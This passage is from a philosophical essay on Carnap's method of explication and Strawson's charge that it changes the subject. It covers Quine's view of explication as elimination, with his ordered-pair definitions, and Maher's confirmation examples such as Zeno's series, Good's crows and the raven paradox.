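1. To arrive, she has to complete infinitely many stages.
2. Each stage takes some time.
3. Infinitely many stretches of time add up to an infinite time.
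4. So she never arrives.

The first stage takes 1/2 second, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and the nth 1/2^n. Let S_n be the time she has used after n stages:

S_n = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... + 1/2^n

Doubling every term gives

2S_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2^(n−1)

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except the 1 at the start and the 1/2^n at the end, so S_n = 1 − 1/2^n.

| Stages completed | Seconds used | Seconds left |
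|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | about 0.999 | about 0.001 |
| 20 | about 0.999999 | about 0.000001 |

Nobody can add infinitely many numbers one after another, so it is not obvious what "the sum of all the stages" means. Mathematicians define it as the limit of the partial sums S_n, which is the number they eventually stay as close to as we like. Here the limit is 1. Every partial sum from the tenth onwards is within a thousandth of 1, because 1/2^10 is 1/1024, and every partial sum from the twentieth onwards is within a millionth. On this definition the stages add up to one second, and the third step of Zeno's argument is false.

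Kemp uses Zeno's paradoxes to illustrate how unsuitable ordinary language can be for such questions. Mathematicians and physicists could not resolve the paradoxes satisfactorily until the nineteenth century, after Newton, Augustin-Louis Cauchy, Karl Weierstrass and many others had made the limit and related concepts rigorous.

A follower of Strawson might object that mathematicians have merely decided to call 1 the sum. The formula for S_n answers this objection, which the definition alone would not, because it shows that the woman has used less than one second however many stages she has completed. Stage n ends 1/2^n seconds before the second is up, so when the second is over, she has no stages left.

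The mathematics also helps explain why the third step seemed right. The total time grows with every stage, and people easily assume that a total that keeps growing must eventually exceed any amount. It does if each stage takes at least some fixed time. At a thousandth of a second each, for example, a million stages take more than sixteen minutes. But when each stage takes half as long as the one before, the total stays below a fixed limit.

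Pointing out that the stages get shorter is not enough, because times that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite total. Suppose the stages took 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 of a second, and so on. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, then the next eight, without end, so the walker would never finish. We need the concept of a limit, or something very like it, to distinguish this walker from one who does finish, and we could not get that concept by describing how people ordinarily use "add up". Carnap's example is therefore better than his critics allow, because here an exact concept provides the kind of diagnosis that Strawson demanded.

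The example does not settle everything, because another version of Zeno's argument does not depend on how long the walk takes. On this version, completing a series of tasks requires doing the last one, and the woman cannot complete her series of stages because it has no last member. Suppose she could count the stages aloud, however short they became. When she arrived, she would have said no last number, which seems impossible. Defining the sum as a limit does not help here, because nobody now disputes that the times add up to one second.

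Someone has to look at the word "complete" instead. Anyone who has done every task on a finite list has also done a last one, so for such lists people never need to ask which of the two they mean. After one second the woman has done every stage, but none of them was the last. The argument seemed sound because people applied to an infinite series a condition that holds for every finite one. This diagnosis describes an ordinary concept, as Strawson recommended, but a philosopher would hardly have noticed the distinction without the mathematical series.

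### Replacement only where precision is needed

Carnap defined explication as replacement, but he did not mean to abolish ordinary concepts. The philosopher Antony Eagle thought he did, and objected that explication treats the old concept as having "no further importance". Maher answers by quoting Carnap's reply to Strawson, where Carnap advised people to use the explicatum "whenever greater precision in communication is desired" (p. 935) and said that some explicata remain chiefly in technical use. Maher's own example is "John will probably be late", which he says nobody could or should replace with an exact statement of probability. He notes that Strawson had understood the restriction, since Strawson too described Carnap as replacing a concept "for certain purposes".

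De Benedetto takes the same passage to show that Carnap judged exactness relative to a task. On this view, a concept may be exact enough for one task and too inexact for another, and one explicandum may have several explicata at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as a feature of the method, along with the possibility of later replacing an explicatum with a more precise one.

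The restriction answers the charge that Carnap wanted to impose scientific language on everyday conversation, but it also weakens his claim that explicata solve the original puzzles. Schroeder and Preston point out that if the new concept takes over only some of the old one's purposes, a defender of explication cannot say without qualification that the two serve the same purposes. The defender must show that the purposes the new concept takes over include the one that matters to the person with the puzzle.

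Maher illustrates the difficulty with the question of whether some evidence makes a hypothesis more probable. Suppose a detective wonders whether mud on the gardener's boots makes it more probable that the gardener is the thief. A philosopher defines an exact function that assigns the hypothesis a value of 0.2 without the evidence and 0.35 with it. But the detective asked about probability in the ordinary sense, so the calculation helps him only if he has reason to think that this function goes up when ordinary probability does. Maher finds no such reason in Carnap's reply, though he goes on to offer a better defence of explication. He adds that a philosopher must understand the explicandum well to judge whether an explicatum can do the same work, and so cannot simply dismiss problems about ordinary language.

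### The pocketknife and the microtome

Carnap ended with an analogy that later writers have quoted more often than any other part of the reply. A natural language, he wrote, resembles a "crude, primitive pocketknife, very useful for a hundred different purposes" (p. 938). For particular purposes people have more efficient tools, such as chisels, cutting machines and finally the microtome, which cuts slices thin enough to examine under a microscope. If a pocketknife is too crude for some job, people try to find out why, and then use it more skilfully, replace it for that job with a more suitable tool, or invent a new one. Carnap thought Strawson's charge was as unreasonable as accusing a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly.

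Maher replies that the bacteriologist draws no criticism because his problem was never about the pocketknife. Strawson was concerned with a person who wants to understand an everyday concept. That person is like someone who wants to know how to use a pocketknife properly, and Carnap's analogy offers him nothing. Pinder adds that a man could learn about pocketknives from a microtome only if he already knew in detail how using one relates to using the other. Strawson had made the same demand when he asked for extra-systematic remarks.

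The reply works only if the puzzle is about the concept. Pinder notes that it sets aside philosophers who follow Kripke and Putnam and ask about knowledge itself. Such a philosopher does resemble the bacteriologist, because he uses the concept only as an instrument. If a better instrument helps him learn more about knowledge, he is justified in using it.

Carnap also implicitly concedes part of Strawson's point. He says that before people change tools, they "try to discover the cause of the failure", and one of the remedies he lists is to go on using the old knife with more skill. Similarly, a philosopher first finds out why an ordinary concept led someone astray, and may then decide that the person only needs to use it more carefully. Strawson asked for very much the same thing, but he counted discovering the cause as part of the solution. Carnap's bacteriologist needs to discover it only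 to get better slices, and if a microtome gives him those, he may never need to know exactly why the knife failed.

### Whether the ordinary concept must be the subject

The reply fails if Carnap meant to help the man who asked how to use his pocketknife. But Carnap may have rejected the demand that a philosopher's inquiry serve that man. The rest of his work makes this reading plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his first priority was to design new concepts, and he treated analyzing existing ones as little more than preparation. Brun (2016) reports A. W. Carus's thesis that explication is the key to everything Carnap undertook after *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). Carus's *Carnap and Twentieth-Century Thought* (2007) begins with the Enlightenment desire to overcome the limits of one's local point of view. For someone with that aim, inherited concepts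 are a starting point and have no special authority.

Carnap could justify rejecting the demand with an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him, that the original problem was never a real one. On this argument, the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language produce the problem in many cases. When people adopt a more precise language, the problem disappears and a clearer one takes its place.

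Kemp recalls an early example, Carnap's criticism of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger used "nothing" as if it named something whose nature one could investigate. Modern logicians paraphrase "Nothing is in the box" as "It is not the case that something is in the box", which contains no such name. Carnap said that nobody could form Heidegger's question "What about this Nothing?" in a well-constructed language.

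This does not prove that the question was confused. If someone designed a language without a word for pain, nobody could use it to ask whether a patient is in pain, but the question would still be a good one. "Nothing" stands where a name could stand but does not work as a name, and that is what counts against Heidegger. This observation about English and German explains how someone could come to ask his question. So to show that a problem is unreal, a philosopher has to give the diagnosis that Strawson required.

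Carnap sometimes gave one, and his best example comes from his own work on confirmation. The logician Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. One way to reach this result starts with two unrelated statements about two fair coins, A ("the first coin landed heads") and B ("the second coin landed heads").

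1. A confirms A.
2. If a statement confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms a stronger hypothesis that implies it. So A confirms "A and B".
3. If a statement confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms whatever follows from that hypothesis. So A confirms B.

Carnap distinguished two exact concepts of confirmation. In one, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the probability of the hypothesis high, say above 0.9. In the other, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before. Learning A raises the probability of "A and B" from 1/4 to 1/2, so the conclusion of the second step is true if "confirms" means "makes more probable" and false if it means "makes highly probable". The rule in the third step is correct for high probability, since whatever follows from a hypothesis is at least as probable as the hypothesis. But it fails for increases in probability,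 because learning A leaves the probability of B at 1/2. The argument seems sound only because people change the meaning of "confirms" between the second and third steps.

Here the exact concepts show where the mistake lies and why people made it. Strawson could rightly reply that one can state the distinction in plain English, as the difference between making something likely and adding to its support. But the distinction is easy to lose track of without the definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap himself failed to draw it properly in parts of the first edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. The example favours Carnap more than most would, because scientists use the word "confirms", while Strawson's objection concerned concepts from outside science.

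Carnap could also justify rejecting the demand, without claiming that the problem is unreal, by saying that an inquiry may have a purpose other than understanding the ordinary concept. Pinder thinks that the analogy of the microtome succeeds to this extent. Astronomers wanted a principled classification of bodies in space, and did not care what had puzzled people about the word "planet". A philosopher who likewise wants a principled classification of states such as knowing, believing and guessing may explicate knowledge without having to solve the argument about dreams. Even a philosopher who wants to solve that argument may explicate some other concept that occurs in it, such as sensory experience. Pinder concludes that Strawson's account of philosophical problems leaves some of them out.

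In this version of the reply, Carnap needs no diagnosis, but he also doesn't claim to have answered Strawson's question. Luke can use a thermometer to find out whether the plate will keep his dinner hot. But if he wants to know how the plate could feel cold to him and warm to Jessica without either of them being wrong, Carnap can only suggest that he ask a more useful question instead.

Luke may decline, and Carnap's own principles gave him no grounds for insisting. As Kemp explains, Carnap held that choosing a language is a practical matter that depends on its users' aims and desires. He called his policy on such choices the principle of tolerance, and wrote that "in logic there are no morals". A philosopher who accepts the principle may recommend his own purposes, but he can't tell Strawson he is mistaken to want to understand the pocketknife.

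## Quine: keep what the old concept was needed for and drop the rest

Carnap asked that people be able to use an explicatum in most cases where they had used the explicandum, but he did not say which cases matter most. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine offered a way to decide. When an expression causes trouble, we should pick out the functions that make it worth having, devise something clear that performs them, and accept whatever other features the substitute has. We then no longer need the old expression, which is why Quine wrote that "explication is elimination" (p. 260).

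Quine dedicated the book to Carnap, his "Teacher and Friend". It came out three years before Strawson's essay on Carnap, so it is not a reply to it. But Quine thanked Strawson in the preface for advice and criticism. He also complained that some Oxford philosophers saw it as their job to examine the subtle irregularities of ordinary language.

### The ordered pair

Quine's model case is the mathematical notion of an ordered pair, which is two objects taken in a particular order. The pair (3, 5) differs from (5, 3), whereas the class {3, 5}, whose only members are 3 and 5, is the same as {5, 3}. Mathematicians use pairs to treat relations as classes. For example, they can take fatherhood to be the class of all pairs like (Abraham, Isaac), in which the first member is male and the second is one of his offspring. A pair must itself be an object to belong to a class.

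It is hard to say what kind of object it is. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it as a mental diagram of two images, one with a symbol meaning "First" attached to it and the other with a symbol meaning "Second". Quine thought it better to admit that "ordered pair" is a "defective noun", which makes sense only in some of the places where nouns normally occur. Another of his defective nouns is "sake". As Raab (2021), in *Quine on Explication*, points out, it is absurd to ask how many sakes there are. People can do without sakes, but mathematicians need pairs as objects, so Quine looked for objects that could serve as pairs. They have to meet only one condition:

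If (x, y) = (z, w), then x = z and y = w.

An ordered pair must determine which object comes first and which comes second. According to Kanamori's *The Empty Set, the Singleton, and the Ordered Pair* (2003), the mathematician Giuseppe Peano stated this condition in 1897 but did not know how to define a pair in terms of his other symbols.

Kazimierz Kuratowski gave the now standard definition in 1921, identifying (x, y) with the class {{x}, {x, y}}. Paul Halmos's textbook chapter *Ordered Pairs* presents this as a case of a general method for recording an order. For each position, we form the class of the objects at or before it. The first position gives {x}, and the second gives {x, y}.

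To check the condition, suppose that {{x}, {x, y}} and {{z}, {z, w}} are the same class, and so have the same members.

1. If x and y are different, {x} has one member and {x, y} has two. The one-member classes on the two sides must match, and so must the two-member classes. So {x} = {z} and {x, y} = {z, w}.
2. It follows that x = z. Taking this shared member away from {x, y} and {z, w} leaves y = w.
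3. If x and y are the same, {x, y} is just {x}, so {x} is the only member on the left. Then {z} and {z, w} must both be {x}, which makes z and w both equal to x. Again x = z and y = w.

Norbert Wiener had published a different definition in 1914, {{{x}, ∅}, {{y}}}, where ∅ is the class with no members. Quine printed a slightly simpler variant. Wiener's version also meets the condition, and the blog The Universe of Discourse (2021) explains why it needs no special case for x = y. The part that contains x always has exactly two members, {x} and ∅, while the part that contains y always has exactly one, so the two parts are always distinct.

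Someone who works only with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on can even use a single number as the pair. Quine gave three formulas for this.

| Version of (x, y) | (3, 5) | (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Kuratowski | {{3}, {3, 5}} | {{5}, {5, 3}} |
| Wiener | {{{3}, ∅}, {{5}}} | {{{5}, ∅}, {{3}}} |
| 2^x · 3^y | 1,944 | 864 |
| 3^x · 2^y | 864 | 1,944 |
| x + (x + y)^2 | 67 | 69 |

All five versions meet the condition. With the formula 2^x · 3^y, for example, we can recover the pair from 1,944 by halving it until the result is odd. Three halvings leave 243, which is 3^5, so the pair is (3, 5).

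### Don't-cares

The five versions contradict one another. The class {3} is a member of Kuratowski's (3, 5) but not of Wiener's, and 864 is (5, 3) under one formula and (3, 5) under another. Quine thought it pointless to ask which is the real ordered pair. All of them are right, he wrote, because they all meet the condition and differ only in ways that don't affect the use of pairs. So a mathematician who adopts 2^x · 3^y, which makes (3, 5) an even number, has not discovered a fact about ordered pairs.

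Quine called such differences "don't-cares", a term he took from computer engineers. Suppose a circuit that displays the digits 0 to 9 has sixteen possible input signals, six of which never occur. The designer can let the circuit do whatever is simplest for those six. Quine's own first example was "Pegasus flies". He considered the sentence neither true nor false, since there is no Pegasus, but his paraphrase, "Something is Pegasus and flies", is false. He didn't mind the change, because nobody had any use for the original.

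Strawson objected to Russell's paraphrase of "The king of France is bald" because it turns a misconceived remark into a false one. Quine cited Strawson's *Introduction to Logical Theory* and answered that critics of Russell had overlooked the don't-cares. Whether a difference is a don't-care depends on the purpose. Quine's answer is fair for a logician who wants simple rules of inference, but Strawson wanted to understand what speakers do with the word "the", and for that purpose the difference between a false remark and a misconceived one matters a great deal.

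This is true even of ordered pairs. In Russell's theory of types, classes form levels, and all the members of a class must come from the same level. Quine, in *On ordered pairs*, noted that Kuratowski's pair is two levels higher than its members, so a mathematician working in that theory cannot put a number and a pair of numbers into one class, though many would like to. McCarty and Scott (2008), in *Reconsidering ordered pairs*, add that Kuratowski's definition fails in theories where {x} does not exist for some classes x, and they propose a new definition that avoids the problem.

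### How this answers Strawson

The charge of changing the subject is most damaging to a philosopher who claims to state what an expression meant all along. Quine, however, wrote "We do not claim synonymy" (p. 258), and he also denied that an explication uncovers what people had unconsciously in mind. Mathematicians who talked about pairs before 1914 were not thinking of {{{x}, ∅}, {{y}}}, but that is no objection to Wiener, who needed only a class that could serve the purposes pairs were used for.

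Strawson could accept this and still ask how the substitute helps a person with a philosophical puzzle. Quine answered that an explication shows that the puzzle arises only from "needless usages" (p. 260). Someone who asks what an ordered pair is assumes that there is one right answer. Once he sees that many different objects would serve, and that mathematicians lose nothing by picking any of them, he has nothing left to ask. In this case Quine also provides the diagnosis that Strawson demanded, by explaining that the question seemed so hard because the person was looking for a fact that would single out one object.

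Quine found it ironic that the philosophers who most deplored such substitutes were mostly followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had hoped to dissolve philosophical problems rather than solve them. In Quine's view, we show that a problem is merely verbal by showing how to avoid the usage that produces it. He observed that someone can benefit from knowing how to do without a concept and still use it for convenience.

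### Where Quine differs from Carnap

Quine thought that he and Carnap agreed about explication. He cited *Meaning and Necessity*, where, as Raab notes, Carnap required only that people be able to use the explicatum in place of the explicandum, not that it be as close as possible in meaning. Gustafsson argues in *Quine's Conception of Explication* that the two conceptions nevertheless differ in important ways.

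Carnap claimed that the zoologists who stopped calling whales fish changed a rule of language and not a belief. According to Gustafsson (2007), in *Carnap och Quine om explikation som filosofisk metod*, Quine recognised no difference in principle between these two kinds of change. On Quine's view, zoologists found that they did better to deny "Whales are fish", a sentence people used to accept. This gives Quine a second reply to Strawson, one that Carnap could not use, because accusing someone of changing the subject, rather than changing his mind about the same subject, requires the distinction that Quine rejected. But the reply doesn't help the man in the armchair, who still can't find the mistake in the argument about dreams, whether we describe a new account of knowledge as a new concept or as a new belief.

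Quine and Carnap also disagreed about what remains of the old question. Carnap would have turned the question of whether non-physical minds exist into a practical one about which language to adopt. Gustafsson explains that Quine considered it a good scientific question and answered no, because bodily states can serve every theoretical purpose for which people had assumed such minds. He did dissolve the further puzzle of how a non-physical mind could move a body.

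Quine asked less of a definition of number than Carnap, who had insisted that a definition of "five" must itself settle what it means to have five fingers. Quine thought that any endless series would serve as the numbers, provided each member has only finitely many members before it. Saying that a man has five fingers then means that his fingers match, one to one, the members of the series that come before 5. *Explication as Elimination* makes clear that Quine was not claiming to know what numbers really are.

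Kemp remarks that Carnap built whole languages from the ground up, while Quine paraphrased the troublesome parts of the language he already had. Raab adds that Carnap wanted explication to advance science, whereas Quine used it to test whether a theory is adequate. A theory of classes is adequate if it supplies objects that can serve as pairs, numbers and everything else worth keeping. Carnap also saw merit in the concept of temperature because physicists could use it to state new laws, while Quine required only that a substitute perform the functions that made the old expression worth having.

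### Who decides what a concept is for

Quine's answer to Strawson depends on a list of the functions worth keeping. He admitted that the ordered pair is unusual because its requirements are so short and explicit. Even in this case, according to Kanamori, Wiener's definition did not impress Russell, who believed that relations, and the order they involve, are real features of the world. A class that encodes the order would not have explained what he wanted to understand. Mathematicians could use the definition anyway because their theorems need only Peano's condition.

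Outside mathematics it is harder to set such objections aside. Quine proposed to treat pain and anger as states of the body, because he thought mental states are worth assuming only if they help to organise a theory, as molecules do. Raab considers this case less clear than that of numbers, since Quine could not paraphrase ordinary talk about the mind in physical terms. The list of what the old concept was needed for is also open to dispute. A woman who tells her dentist that her tooth hurts is not proposing a theory of her behaviour, and someone who believes in non-physical minds will say that Quine left out the main thing the word "pain" is for.

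Quine and Carnap disagreed about the function of the term "analytic", which both applied to sentences such as "No bachelor is married". Carnap took such sentences to be true by stipulation, and used the concept to separate the choice of a language from questions of fact. On Quine's later definition, as Kemp describes it, a sentence is analytic for a person who learned that it was true by learning to use its words. This definition covers many of the usual examples, but it does not serve Carnap's purpose, because people can learn a sentence in this way and later have good reason to reject it. The dispute continues in Lavers's *Mathematics is (mostly) Analytic* (2025), which defends a definition meant to satisfy Quine's own standards for explication.

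The plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke, and a follower of Quine can offer them more than a thermometer. People use "warm" to predict what a plate will do to butter, to tell others what to expect when they touch it, and to report their own sensations. Temperature serves the first purpose well, the second roughly and the third not at all, so we can use a separate phrase, "feels warm to me", for the third. Luke can then say everything he needed "warm" for, but he can't use either expression to restate the argument that the plate has no warmth of any kind. This also leads to Pinder's explanation that the argument seemed sound because one word was serving two purposes.

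But the explanation comes from the list, and the new expressions only put the list to use. To write the list, someone had to notice that people use "warm" for their own sensations as well as for plates, and Strawson can fairly call this the descriptive task.

Quine could answer that a description shows what people do with a word but not which of those things are worth doing. He left that judgment to the speaker, who decides whether a substitute serves his purposes and may change those purposes as he goes. What goes on the list of things a word is needed for is therefore partly a choice, and in philosophical disputes that choice often decides the outcome. Suppose a philosopher says that we need "know" only to pick out people whose word we can trust. The possibility that the man in the armchair is dreaming becomes a don't-care, since people who ask him where the armchair is don't need to rule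 it out. A sceptic will reply that people also use "know" to claim that they could not be mistaken, and that the argument about dreams was always about this claim. The philosopher cannot answer the sceptic by pointing to the list, because they disagree about what should be on it.

The same thing happens with responsibility. One philosopher thinks the concept serves to discourage harmful acts, and proposes that a person is responsible for an act if blaming people like him makes such acts rarer. Another objects that this would sometimes make a man responsible for something he could not have avoided, since blaming him might still frighten others into taking more care. The first philosopher may call this case a don't-care, but the second considers it an injustice. Kemp quotes Quine's remark that when the word "person" proves too vague for some new need, we adopt a convention "or receive a disguised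 one from the Supreme Court". A court can likewise settle how judges will use "responsible", but its ruling cannot make the case a don't-care for the man imprisoned for an act he could not have avoided.

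## Using the precise concept as evidence about the ordinary one

Carnap's reply gave no reason to think that a detective could use a philosopher's exact function to determine whether the mud on a gardener's boots was evidence of theft. In 2007 Maher tried to supply such a reason. He proposed using the exact concept as evidence about the ordinary one, so that the ordinary question remains the subject throughout.

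Suppose someone wants to know whether an ordinary sentence S is true. They devise exact counterparts for the concepts in S, use them to write a corresponding sentence S′, and work out whether S′ is true. Maher granted Strawson that this does not by itself settle whether S is true, but he thought it could help in three ways.

1. In trying to write S′, people often discover that S was ambiguous or incomplete.
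2. If the exact concepts agree well with the ordinary ones in other cases, people have a reason to expect agreement in this case too, and so to think that S is true if S′ is true and false if S′ is false.
3. People can translate the proof or disproof of S′ back into ordinary terms and see whether it still seems sound. If it does, they have a direct argument about S.

The detective could benefit in all three ways. Before assigning any numbers, the philosopher has to ask what else the detective knows. If the gardener spent the afternoon digging, his boots would be muddy whether or not he was the thief, so the original question was incomplete. If the function's value rose in past cases where experienced detectives thought the evidence counted against a suspect, its rise here is some reason to think that this evidence counts too. The detective can also ask why the value rose. The mud raised it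 from 0.2 to 0.35, which requires the gardener to be a little over twice as likely to have muddy boots if he is the thief as if he is not. The detective can assess that reason without using the function.

The main risk in this procedure is in going from S′ back to S. Giovanni Boniolo objected in 2003 that people who define concepts may wrongly believe their definitions are right. Maher answered that an explicator defines only the exact concept, and cannot get it wrong because he stipulates its meaning. But he may have confused several ordinary concepts with one another at the start, or his exact concept may differ from the ordinary one in a way that matters for the question. Pinder finds similar arguments in several other defenders of explication, and notes that these arguments require a philosopher to keep using both concepts.

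### When a black crow counts against "All crows are black"

Maher illustrated his proposal with a claim by the French philosopher Jean Nicod. Nicod held that, for a law of the form "All F are G", a case of F in which G is present is "favourable to the law" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a white swan would support the law that all swans are white. Maher took Nicod to mean that finding something that is both F and G always makes "All F are G" more probable.

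In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a counterexample to the claim, although the claim seems almost too obvious to need defending. In his example, we know that we live in one of two worlds, and somebody picks a bird at random from ours.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that the bird is a black crow | 1 in 10,001 | about 1 in 1,001 |

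All crows are black in World 1 but not in World 2. The bird turns out to be a black crow, which was about ten times as likely in World 2, so the observation favours World 2. If we initially thought the two worlds equally probable, the probability that all crows are black has fallen from 50% to about 9%.

The black crow counts against the law because we already knew that black crows are much more common in the world that also has a white one. With different background knowledge, the same bird would count in the law's favour. Suppose World 1 had 1,000 black crows, while World 2 had 999 black crows and one white one, again with a million other birds in each. A black crow would then be slightly more likely in World 1, by 1,000 to 999.

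So Nicod's claim has no definite truth value until someone specifies what the observer already knows. Maher thought that anyone who tries to define an exact counterpart of "confirms" will soon notice this omission, because they have to decide whether to include background evidence in the definition. This is the first of Maher's three kinds of help, and Nicod's claim is a good example of its value because many readers had accepted the claim without noticing that it was incomplete.

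But someone then has to choose how to complete the claim, and the exact concept does not determine the choice. We could ask whether black crows confirm the law given everything zoologists now know, or given only that crows exist. Schroeder and Preston add that an incomplete statement does not always need completing. Sometimes, they think, we should say that it is neither true nor false, as when someone asks which of two perfect copies is the original person.

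### Nicod's claim with no background evidence

Hempel, the logician who studied the rules of confirmation in the 1940s, thought Nicod's claim should apply only to people with no background evidence. With this restriction, Good's two worlds are not a counterexample. Hempel believed the restricted claim was true, but Good argued that even the restricted claim was false.

Maher took up the restricted claim. In a 2004 paper he had defined an exact counterpart of confirmation, restated Nicod's claim in terms of it, and proved the restated claim false. He then used the other two methods to assess the ordinary claim. He had argued that his exact concept corresponds well with ordinary confirmation in other cases, which gave him some reason to expect that it would here too. He also translated his proof into an argument about unicorns.

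By the usual rules of logic, "All unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so we are now almost certain that it is true. Finding a white unicorn would make it less probable, because we would then have to take seriously the possibility that there are unicorns of other colours.

A model much simpler than Maher's shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are only two objects, and there is a 99% chance that unicorns are impossible. If they are possible (a 1% chance), each object has an even chance of being a unicorn, and each unicorn has an even chance of being white. We then examine the first object and find that it is a white unicorn.

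| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The first object is a non-white unicorn | 0.25% | 0% |
| The second object is a non-white unicorn | 0.25% | 25% |
| All unicorns are white | about 99.6% | 75% |

The discovery rules out one possible exception to the law but makes the other a hundred times more probable. Maher's translated argument depends on the same comparison. Most people can follow the argument without the numbers, but the numbers show that the second effect can be much larger than the first.

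Schroeder and Preston object that the unicorn story does involve background evidence, since we think unicorns unlikely because of what we have learned about the world. They make a similar complaint about a worked example in Maher's 2004 paper. It also has only two objects, and Maher gave each a probability of 0.001 of being a raven and 0.1 of being black. Schroeder and Preston argue that these numbers are fanciful unless they come from experience, and that even then nobody has a reason to apply them to two unknown objects.

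A defender can partly answer this. Someone who had observed nothing could still think it improbable that a given object is a horse-like animal with a single horn, because an object can fail to fit such a detailed description in many ways. And since Nicod's claim is supposed to hold for every F and G, one reasonable set of starting probabilities is enough to refute it, even if other sets would be just as reasonable.

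But it matters whether the chosen set is reasonable, and agreement in other cases does little to show whether it is. Everybody who makes ordinary judgements about evidence already knows a great deal. If Maher's exact concept matches all those judgements, we have good reason to trust it about detectives and crows, but not much reason to trust it about a person who knows nothing. So the unicorn argument has to support most of the conclusion by itself. It shows convincingly that a positive instance can lower the probability of a law whose subject is very improbable. It gives weaker support to the claim that this holds with no evidence at all, a situation in which nobody has ever used the ordinary concept.

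### White shoes and black ravens

Schroeder and Preston also examine Maher's treatment of a better-known problem, which Hempel raised. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens", because both rule out only non-black ravens. By Nicod's claim, a white shoe confirms the second statement, since it is neither black nor a raven. It therefore seems to confirm the first as well, although hardly anyone would look at shoes to find out whether all ravens are black.

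Maher thought that refuting Nicod's claim was enough to remove the paradox, because the argument relies on that claim. But he also accepted the argument's strange conclusion, that a white shoe can confirm the law that all ravens are black. In his two-object example, learning that the first object is neither black nor a raven lowers the probability that the second is a non-black raven from 0.0009 to 0.0006. It also shows that the first object is not a counterexample. Maher concluded that the white shoe result should not surprise us when we understand the situation better.

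Schroeder and Preston reply that Maher's refutation concerns cases in which we doubt that any Fs exist. We know that ravens exist, so the paradox requires only a weaker version of Nicod's claim, limited to things we know to exist, and the unicorn example does not refute this version. They are right. Good's crow example does count against the weaker version, because we know that there are crows in both worlds, but only for people with the unusual knowledge he described.

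In a 2009 article, Schroeder offered a different diagnosis of the paradox, based on how people actually gather evidence. The argument behind the paradox treats the world as one big bag from which we draw objects at random. Schroeder thought the world was more like many bags whose contents we roughly know in advance. If I know that my wardrobe contains no birds, nothing I take out of it could have been a non-black raven, so finding a white shoe there has no bearing on whether all ravens are black.

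This explanation is good, meets Strawson's demand for an account of why the argument misled people, and is compatible with the exact concept. If I know that there are no birds in the wardrobe, I am just as likely to find a white shoe there whether or not all ravens are black, so finding one does not change the law's probability. Schroeder and Preston complain that when philosophers explicate confirmation as a rise in probability, virtually every observation either confirms or disconfirms a given statement. But whether an observation is neutral depends on how someone made it. The mistake in the paradox is the assumption that the observer drew from one big bag, and a philosopher can correct that assumption without giving up the exact concept.

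Another of their objections is harder to answer. When someone is about to throw a fair die ten times, the probability that all ten throws will be sixes is about one in 60 million. If the first nine are sixes, that probability rises to one in six, so on the exact definition the nine sixes have confirmed "All ten throws will be sixes". But the chance of a six on the tenth throw is still one in six. Schroeder and Preston, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, say that scientists count a generalisation as confirmed only when the cases they have examined make the remaining ones more credible. They also point out that, by one of Maher's own theorems, no evidence can confirm a generalisation about an unlimited number of things, such as Newton's first law of motion.

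They conclude that Maher has changed the subject from scientific confirmation to something else. The die example shows that the two concepts differ, but it doesn't rule out an exact concept that matches scientific usage better. A philosopher could require that the evidence also raise the probability of the unexamined cases, and the nine sixes would then confirm nothing. Still, nobody could have derived this correction from Maher's definition. Goodman, Schroeder and Preston found the fault by comparing the definition with what scientists count as evidence, which is the kind of comparison Strawson thought would contribute most.

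### A dilemma for the return journey

Schroeder and Preston present their general objection as a dilemma. If the exact concept differs considerably from the ordinary one, a philosopher may find a proof for S′ that is not available for S, but that proof doesn't help with the original problem. If the difference is too small to affect which statements are true or which arguments are sound, they find it hard to see how switching concepts could help, since the philosopher might as well argue directly about S. Even if the exact concept helped him think of the argument, he can leave the concept in his notebooks and publish only the argument.

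They support the first half of the dilemma by arguing that it is a mistake to infer that the old and exact concepts will agree on the question at issue because they agree elsewhere. People replace a concept because they have trouble answering some question with it, and the exact concept gives an answer precisely because it differs from the old one at that point.

This objection is strong if nothing in the ordinary concept determines an answer. A philosopher's definition of a person may agree with ordinary judgements about bank clerks, twins and people who have lost their memories, but this gives us no reason to accept what it implies about a machine that makes two copies of someone if the ordinary concept leaves that case open. But people may also fail to answer a question because they haven't worked out what their concept implies. A child can have a definite concept of multiplication without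 knowing what 48 times 27 is. If a calculator has been right whenever she could check it, she has good reason to trust its answer. Good's crows are like the multiplication, because once somebody compares the two chances, hardly anyone wants to say that the ordinary concept of evidence left the matter open.

The multiplication example also counts against the second half of the dilemma. Roman and Arabic numerals stand for the same numbers, so the same calculations are correct in both. Yet most people who can multiply 48 by 27 on paper would have great trouble multiplying XLVIII by XXVII. The way a problem is stated can therefore greatly affect how easily people find the answer, even when the answer is the same. Similarly, an exact concept that makes a mistake easier to find is useful even when a philosopher could in principle have found the mistake without it.

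The suggestion about notebooks overlooks the need to check an argument. A reader who is told only that a white unicorn would make us take the possibility of other unicorns more seriously will find it hard to say whether this outweighs the support that the animal gives to the law. With even a crude model, he can see that the law's probability falls from 99.6% to 75%, and he can vary the assumptions himself. In such a case, the calculation is part of the reason for believing the conclusion.

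The dilemma also omits the case where two concepts differ in some respects and agree in others. The exact concept of probability assigns numbers where the ordinary one usually does not, but Good's argument relies only on a feature they share, namely that evidence favours the hypothesis on which it was more likely to turn up. A proof about the exact concept also holds for the ordinary one when every step depends only on shared features. Checking this requires comparing the two concepts at each step.

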